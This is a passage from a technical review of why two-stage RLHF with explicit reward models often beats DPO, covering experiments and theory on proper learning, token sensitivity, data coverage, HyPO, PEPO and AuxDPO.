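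No human comparisons existed for this task, so GPT-4o wrote pairs of two-word summaries, chose the better one in each pair, and wrote the reference summaries for the test. The 1.4-billion-parameter starting model had a win rate of 6.3% against these references. Offline DPO raised it to 21.9%, and a round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%. This 1.3-point gain from online DPO is much smaller than the 9.6-point gain for full summaries. With 6,000 test posts, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points for single runs, or 0.4 for averages of three independent runs, so there may be a small real gain.

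The prediction was therefore roughly right. The policy still lost to GPT-4o's summaries more than three-quarters of the time, so it had room to improve. But there could also be a more mundane reason why online training didn't work with shorter responses.

Suppose that at each token a model has two plausible choices, one twice as likely as the other. At a temperature of 0.1, the likelier choice becomes 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. If each summary has 53 tokens, a set of 25 has about a 73% chance of including at least two different summaries. With five tokens each, the chance is about 11%. When all 25 are identical, the best and worst are the same, so training on the pair with DPO teaches the model nothing. These probabilities are invented, and in real models the choices at some tokens are closer to equally likely, but short summaries will generally produce more duplicates. Counting the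 distinct summaries among the 25, or repeating the experiment at a higher temperature, would show whether this matters.

Coverage also changes with length. There are far fewer possible responses of five tokens than of 53, and only some of them make sense as two-word summaries. An explanation based on gaps in the preference data would therefore also predict a smaller advantage for online training on two-word summaries.

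### A reward based on hidden references

In the second test, Swamy and colleagues kept full-length summaries and made the reward more complicated. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary in the same order. For example, if the reference is "my dog ate my homework" and the model writes "the dog ate homework", the shared words are "dog ate homework", which make up three of the model's four words and three of the reference's five. The version of ROUGE-L used here combines these two fractions into a score of 0.67.

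For each training post, they sampled 25 summaries from the starting model and used the ones with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores as a preference pair. They then trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model and tested it on new posts.

| Training | ROUGE-L score |
|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.354 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 0.352 |
| Offline DPO, two passes through the data | 0.358 |

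Online DPO brought no improvement, as the hypothesis predicts. Swamy and colleagues argue that a perfect reward model would have to store the reference summary for every post, and a policy with the same information could copy it out, so judging a summary would be about as complicated as writing one. They point to the small gain from a second pass as evidence that offline DPO hadn't reached its limit.

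But the reward model's only inputs are the post and the summary, so it can't predict the exact wording of the reference unless it has memorised references it effectively encountered in training. For a new post, it can only estimate the likely overlap between the summary and the reference from the post's content. If this estimate is poor, the reward model will rank new summaries badly and online training will fail, however complicated the policy is. The reward model's accuracy at predicting ROUGE-L would help distinguish the two explanations, but Swamy and colleagues don't report it.

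Storing references also wouldn't help on the new posts that count in the test. To do well on those, a model has to predict what a typical person would write. Recognising a typical summary may still be easier than producing one, so it isn't obvious that the test removed the difference it was meant to remove.

The offline data were also unusually good. In the main experiment, only online DPO trained on the best and worst of 25 samples from the policy. Here offline DPO did too, and those samples were selected using the true metric. Online DPO then had to improve on this with labels from an imperfect reward model, so it would probably gain little or nothing even if the reward were simple.

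The two tests weakly support the hypothesis. Online training could have kept its usual advantage and didn't, but each test changed several things besides the relative difficulty of judging and writing. A more convincing test would hold the length, the source of the training pairs and the quality of the labels fixed, and use a series of rewards that range from easy to hard to judge. The hypothesis would then predict the size of the advantage for each one.

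### Other tasks and larger comparisons

All of these experiments used one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues trained policies on preferences at only the two smaller model sizes, and ran the two-word and ROUGE-L tests only on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The results show that the equivalence of the two routes can fail in practice, even with the same data and starting model, but not how often it fails or whether the cause is the same in a much larger model that writes long answers.

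Other work suggests that the advantage of online training isn't limited to summarisation. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared offline DPO with online DPO and with "semi-online" versions, which update the sample-generating model only at intervals, on both tasks with checkable answers and open-ended instructions. Offline DPO improved on the initial model in both cases, but online and semi-online training did much better. On open-ended instructions, online DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that corrects for answer length, by 56.6% relative to offline DPO, and the score on ArenaHard, another benchmark, by 45.6%.

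Online DPO also did slightly better than GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the advantage doesn't depend on replacing DPO with a different loss. The semi-online versions did about as well as fully online DPO, which makes it less worrying that Swamy and colleagues generated their samples in a single batch. But response length collapsed on checkable tasks when the reference model stayed fixed during online DPO. The choice of reference model can therefore have large effects, and it was one of the things that varied in the summarisation experiments.

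This broader comparison doesn't test the explanation, because when a program checks the answer to a new problem, the label adds information that wasn't in the original data, and online training should do better anyway. Testing the explanation requires a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the offline policy.

Factual questions might be a more natural place to look for tasks where a reward model gives no advantage. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues found no generation-verification gap for Qwen-2 models on the factual questions in Natural Questions. It also mentions work by West and colleagues on cases where models are better at generating answers than at judging them. If the hypothesis is right, a reward model should bring little benefit on tasks like these. But Song and colleagues measured whether a model could improve its answers by filtering them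 with its own judgements, not how complicated a reward or policy is. A model that doesn't know a fact can neither state it nor check it, so again the reward model might fail simply because it lacks the information.

Swamy and colleagues also predict a larger advantage when a task requires more planning, as in long conversations or robotics. Their two-word test only shortened the summaries, and the drop from 53 tokens to five changed much besides length. Summaries of 10, 25, 100 and 200 tokens, with human comparisons at each length, would test the prediction more directly. Training would need little compute at these model sizes, since none of the original runs took more than eight hours, but collecting the human comparisons would be expensive.

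## Other explanations for the advantage of reward models

Explicit reward models judge held-out comparisons better than implicit ones, and policies trained with explicit models do better than policies trained by offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues argue that both results occur because a reward is simpler to learn than a policy. Other researchers attribute the results to the particular words in the responses, to gaps in the preference data or to limits on what the policy can express. Some of these explanations cover only one of the two results.

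### Judging without generating

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model trained with DPO, which is both a judge and a generator, can judge well before it has learned to generate well. They assume that every response is either correct or incorrect, and call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one.

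We can build an implicit verifier from the reference policy by multiplying the probability of each correct response by e^(δ/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), so every correct response scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one. But the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β).

If δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is e^5, or about 148. If the reference policy answers correctly once in a million attempts, the new policy does so about once in 6,700 attempts, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

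This policy is also the exact soft-optimal policy when correct responses get a reward of δ and incorrect ones get 0. Two-stage RLHF with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation would therefore return the same policy and fail just as often. The penalty for leaving the reference policy causes these failures, so a DPO model's failure to generate correct answers doesn't by itself show that it learned less than RLHF would have.

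The factor e^(δ/β) doesn't depend on the prompt, but it can be very large. A margin of 0.5 means that judges prefer the correct response 62% of the time. If they preferred it 80% of the time, the margin would be 1.39 and the factor about a million, so the policy would answer correctly about half the time. At 90%, it would almost always answer correctly. An implicit model can rank perfectly with any positive margin. But one that also matches the judges' preference rates can be a poor generator only if those rates are close to 50%, β is large or correct responses are extremely rare.

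The ratio of δ to β also affects how far ahead the policy must plan. In the earlier example of a logical formula with 20 variables and one solution, the ratio was 20, and the soft-optimal policy got the first bit right about 99.9% of the time. If the ratio is 5, it gets the first bit right only 50.007% of the time, and the last eight bits, which can be filled in at most 256 ways, contribute 91% of the solution's implicit reward. An implicit reward model can therefore assign most of the reward when the response is nearly complete, which weakens Swamy and colleagues' claim that fitting log-probabilities is as hard as learning to plan.

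### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that follows edges, visits every vertex once and returns to its starting point. Checking a proposed route requires looking at each step only once, but no known method quickly finds such a route in every graph that has one.

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models, both starting from the language model Pythia-1B, on pairs of vertex orderings. In each pair, the preferred ordering formed a Hamiltonian cycle and the other did not. Averaged over three random seeds, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit ones 98.0%. The implicit models generated no correct cycles, even for graphs they had trained on.

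The theorem shows that an accurate implicit judge exists, but the proper-learning hypothesis is about whether training will find it from a limited number of comparisons. The experiment bears on this more directly, and its result goes against the hypothesis. Finding a cycle is much harder than checking one, so under the hypothesis the explicit models should have had a clear advantage, but they did slightly worse.

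The task may have been unusually easy for an implicit model, though. A policy can detect a missing edge as soon as it reaches the next vertex, while a fault in a summary may depend on the whole text. The policy could therefore rank most pairs correctly just by giving low probability to steps that don't follow an edge. Every test response was also an ordering of the vertices, so the policy could give most of its probability to other text without losing accuracy. Both kinds of model were near 100% accuracy, so any difference between them had to be small. Training both on much smaller sets of comparisons would test the hypothesis better.

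Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately. If they are right, Swamy and colleagues lose one of their main pieces of evidence, because the lower scores of implicit reward models on held-out comparisons would need a different explanation.

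### Sensitivity to particular tokens

Razin and colleagues argue that implicit reward models do worse because they rely too much on the exact tokens in a response. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and each response is a single token. The training data rank "Yes" above "No", and the test compares "Sure" with "Never".

Both kinds of reward model start from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that the network computes from its input text. An explicit model scores a finished response with a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation. A training step on "Yes" and "No" changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two representations. If the network represents "Sure" much like "Yes" and "Never" much like "No", the same step also raises the score of "Sure" and lowers the score of "Never".

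A language model instead has a separate set of weights for each token and applies them to the representation of the prompt. If training changes only this last layer, the step adjusts the weights for "Yes" and "No" but not those for "Sure" and "Never". The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" may still shift, because all the probabilities must sum to 1, but they shift by the same amount, so the implicit model learns nothing about which of the two is better.

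Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions, an implicit model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance throughout training, however good the representations are. The explicit model eventually ranks every pair correctly that a support vector machine trained on the same representations would rank correctly.

In longer responses, an implicit model can do worse than chance because raising the probability of one word can lower that of a similar word. Suppose "great" and "excellent" could both fill a gap in a sentence, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and many other words share the rest. When training raises the score of a response containing "great", the effect on another response is proportional to a coefficient that Razin and colleagues derive. The coefficient is about 0.34 if the other response also has "great" in the same place, but −0.46 if it has "excellent", so rewarding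 one response can lower the score of a paraphrase.

They demonstrated this with four small language models and prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They trained both kinds of reward model to prefer four responses that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, which means they almost completely reversed the ranking. However, training in this experiment changed the whole network, not just the last layer.

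With eight hand-written responses, a model can easily overfit to particular words. Razin and colleagues therefore also trained reward models from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, which contains comparisons from general chat, and the other on RewardMATH, which contains mathematics problems. For the UltraFeedback models, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

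| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same set | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different set of mathematics problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

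The fifth row fits their explanation well, but the second row is less clear. Explicit models were more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but their advantage was smaller than on the original wording, because they lost 8.7 points and implicit models lost 4.4. Razin and colleagues argue that new examples from the same set already resemble a change of wording, since they have a similar structure but different words. That may be true, but it makes the explanation harder to test with these data.

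In the third row, implicit models did better by almost 10 points. Neither the proper-learning hypothesis nor sensitivity to tokens explains this, and Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

They also examined two smaller differences between the models. An implicit reward depends on the representations of partial responses as well as the complete response, and it subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy. They tested explicit models that used the partial representations and implicit models without a reference, and found that neither difference accounted for the gap. A third kind of reward model scores a response by the probability that a language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. It behaved similarly to the explicit models, so the problem comes from basing the score on the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from using token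 probabilities in general.

Razin and colleagues, like Swamy and colleagues, claim that two models able to represent similar rewards can learn different ones from the same data, because training favours different functions in each. They disagree about what makes the explicit model's functions better. The two accounts differ most clearly on single-token responses, where Swamy and colleagues' proper-learning hypothesis predicts no advantage for explicit models, while Razin and colleagues' theorem implies one whenever the test uses new tokens.

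### Responses missing from the data

The coverage explanation concerns policies rather than judges. It starts from DPO's lack of control over responses that are missing from the preference data.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy returns A half the time, B half the time and C never. If A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0 and β = 1, the best policy returns A 73% of the time and B 27%. Another policy returns A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90%. The ratio of A to B is the same in both policies, so DPO gives them the same loss on data that contain only A and B. But the second policy's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

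Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail like this even when its implicit rewards are close to the true rewards on the responses the reference policy produces, and not merely correct up to a constant. For example, if the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 too low and β = 0.1, their probabilities shrink by a factor of e, which frees 63% of the total for C.

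Two-stage RLHF avoids this problem because it samples from the policy during training. If the policy starts returning C, C appears among the samples and the penalty rises. Song and colleagues also assume that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then at most 2R/β.

Their theorems use two measures of coverage. Global coverage is the largest factor by which any policy in the class can exceed the reference policy's probability for any response. Local coverage is the same factor, restricted to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. If the reward has mean squared error ε on the reference policy's responses, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most on the order of √ε times the global factor. The bound for RLHF replaces the global factor with the local one, which is never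 larger and may be much smaller.

Song and colleagues show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it could discard every policy whose KL divergence exceeds 2R/β. This result does not require the reward to be simpler than the policy.

Raheja and Pochhi describe the difference as one of exploration, since an online method can discover good responses missing from the data. But if the reward model learned only from the original comparisons, its score for a new response is an extrapolation. Suppose the reference policy returns C once in a million attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores C 2 points above A and B. With β = 1, the soft-optimal policy still returns C only about 7 times in a million. With β = 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of C by e^20, and the policy returns C 99.8% of the time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local factor can be exponentially large, so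 RLHF also needs reasonable coverage.

### Fresh samples without labels

Song and colleagues used their theory to design hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on the original comparisons with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. It uses no reward model and no labels for those samples.

They tested HyPO on the summarisation task that Swamy and colleagues later used. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the table gives averages over three seeds.

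| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Fresh samples thus improved the summaries even though no reward model scored them. The proper-learning hypothesis doesn't predict this gain, because HyPO never restricts its search to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The gain is somewhat uncertain for the smaller model, whose win rates had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across seeds. The gain might also have been smaller against a better-tuned DPO baseline.

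Song and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. DPO lowered its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate corrected for length rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

However, Song and colleagues concede that HyPO's win rate on summarisation is still below published results for two-stage RLHF with PPO. A better penalty therefore seems to close only part of the gap. The rest could come from the reward model, as Swamy and colleagues argue, or from other differences between PPO and HyPO.

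### Coverage that improves during training

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) extends the coverage explanation to the case where DPO collects new comparisons from the current policy in each round. Earlier work had mostly treated coverage as fixed, but in this setting it improves as the policy improves.

Suppose the starting policy returns the best response 1% of the time. Only about 2% of random pairs compare that response with a different one. If the first round of training raises its probability to 30%, that share rises to 42%, so the next batch contains about 21 times as many useful comparisons.

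For a simple policy class that contains the best policy, Kim and colleagues prove that online DPO needs on the order of C·ln(1/ε) comparisons to reach an error of ε, where C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the best one. Any method that samples only from the starting policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 23,000 comparisons for online DPO and 1 million for the other methods. The logarithmic rate can't hold for very small errors, because each noisy comparison provides limited information. Even with ideal coverage, halving a very small error takes about four times as many comparisons.

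The result also requires fresh labels that follow the true preferences. It explains why asking people about the policy's latest responses helps, but not why a reward model fitted to the original comparisons should. Kim and colleagues also propose a way to choose pairs that removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, so much of the advantage comes from the choice of comparisons.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, kept the original comparisons and made DPO more conservative. They point out that RLHF and DPO both rely too heavily on their estimated rewards, whether explicit or implicit. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common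 scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three policies give a response adjusted probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, PEPO uses 0.01 before rescaling.

With finite sets of prompts and responses, PEPO's guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy PEPO is compared with, instead of every policy in the class. Barla and colleagues also report that PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. But exact sampling becomes slow when the policies disagree, because most attempts are rejected.

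A developer can reduce the coverage problem without training an explicit reward model, as PEPO does. PEPO also resembles the majority votes that need fewer examples than a proper learner. A single network of the same kind generally can't represent the combined policy, so PEPO gets its guarantee by using a policy outside the policy class.

### Rewards that the policy can't express

Full coverage doesn't help if the policy class is too limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that with unlimited comparisons, DPO finds the implicit reward that best predicts the preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. These weights can change which response the policy favours unless the policy class can express the true reward.

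In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy chooses among them at random. A single number θ determines the policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio e^θ to e^(−θ) to 1. A positive θ favours A, and a negative θ favours B, the best response. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns that A is better than C. It can make A more likely than C only by raising θ, which also makes B less likely.

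With β = 10, θ is then about 0.1, and the policy returns A 36.7% of the time, B 30.1% and C 33.2%. Its average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B instead, θ would be about −0.05 and the average reward would rise to 2.02. When the other two pairs are equally common, DPO lowers the average reward once comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data.

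Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model always gives a θ of about −0.05 here, because the second stage weights responses by how often the policy produces them rather than by how often they appear in the comparisons. DPO fails more severely here than in Shi and colleagues' example with a restricted policy class, where it only stayed at the reference policy.

The reference policy in this example gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage is as good as possible. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO. Song and colleagues prove that it is sufficient, but they assume that DPO's implicit reward is nearly correct on the reference policy's responses. The two results are consistent because a misspecified policy class can make this assumption impossible to satisfy.

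Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty discourages values that would change which policy is best. In the example, the added numbers could be 2.5 for A and B and 1 for C. Since A and B get the same amount, this doesn't favour either, and the policy only has to account for the remaining rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. These correspond to the RLHF solution, θ = −0.05.

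They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. DPO raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. When they trained on some MMLU-Pro questions and tested on others, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO may therefore correct a real weakness of DPO, but the experiments didn't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show how much of RLHF's advantage this weakness explains.

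Under the proper-learning hypothesis, Swamy and colleagues expect RLHF's advantage to disappear with unlimited comparisons. But if the policy class can't express the true reward, more comparisons of the same kind won't remove the advantage. Such misspecification could therefore also explain the roughly constant advantage they found across smaller data sets.

### What training recipes can show

Liu and colleagues call two-stage RLHF the standard framework for aligning language models, but developers can combine it with DPO. They can use a reward model to label pairs for DPO, as Swamy and colleagues did. They can also repeat online DPO over several rounds, which Raheja and Pochhi call iterative DPO, or run DPO on stored comparisons and then use reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to filter training data.

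A training report that describes such a combination is evidence that the developer found it useful. If the report gives scores after each stage, it may also show that reinforcement learning improved a model already trained with DPO. But it rarely shows what caused the improvement, because the stages usually differ in prompts, labels and compute as well as algorithms.

Barla and colleagues point out that the responses compared in UltraFeedback came from a pool of language models, including GPT-4. A smaller model trained on them may rarely produce similar responses, so reinforcement learning on its own samples could help by improving coverage, even if the reward is no simpler than the policy.

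Developers might reasonably accept a somewhat worse policy from DPO because it costs less, so its continued use doesn't count against the proper-learning hypothesis either. To find out why RLHF does better, a developer would have to start from the same model and comparisons and change one thing at a time. Adding HyPO's penalty to DPO would test the effect of staying near the reference policy, and adding paraphrases of the same responses would test sensitivity to the exact tokens.
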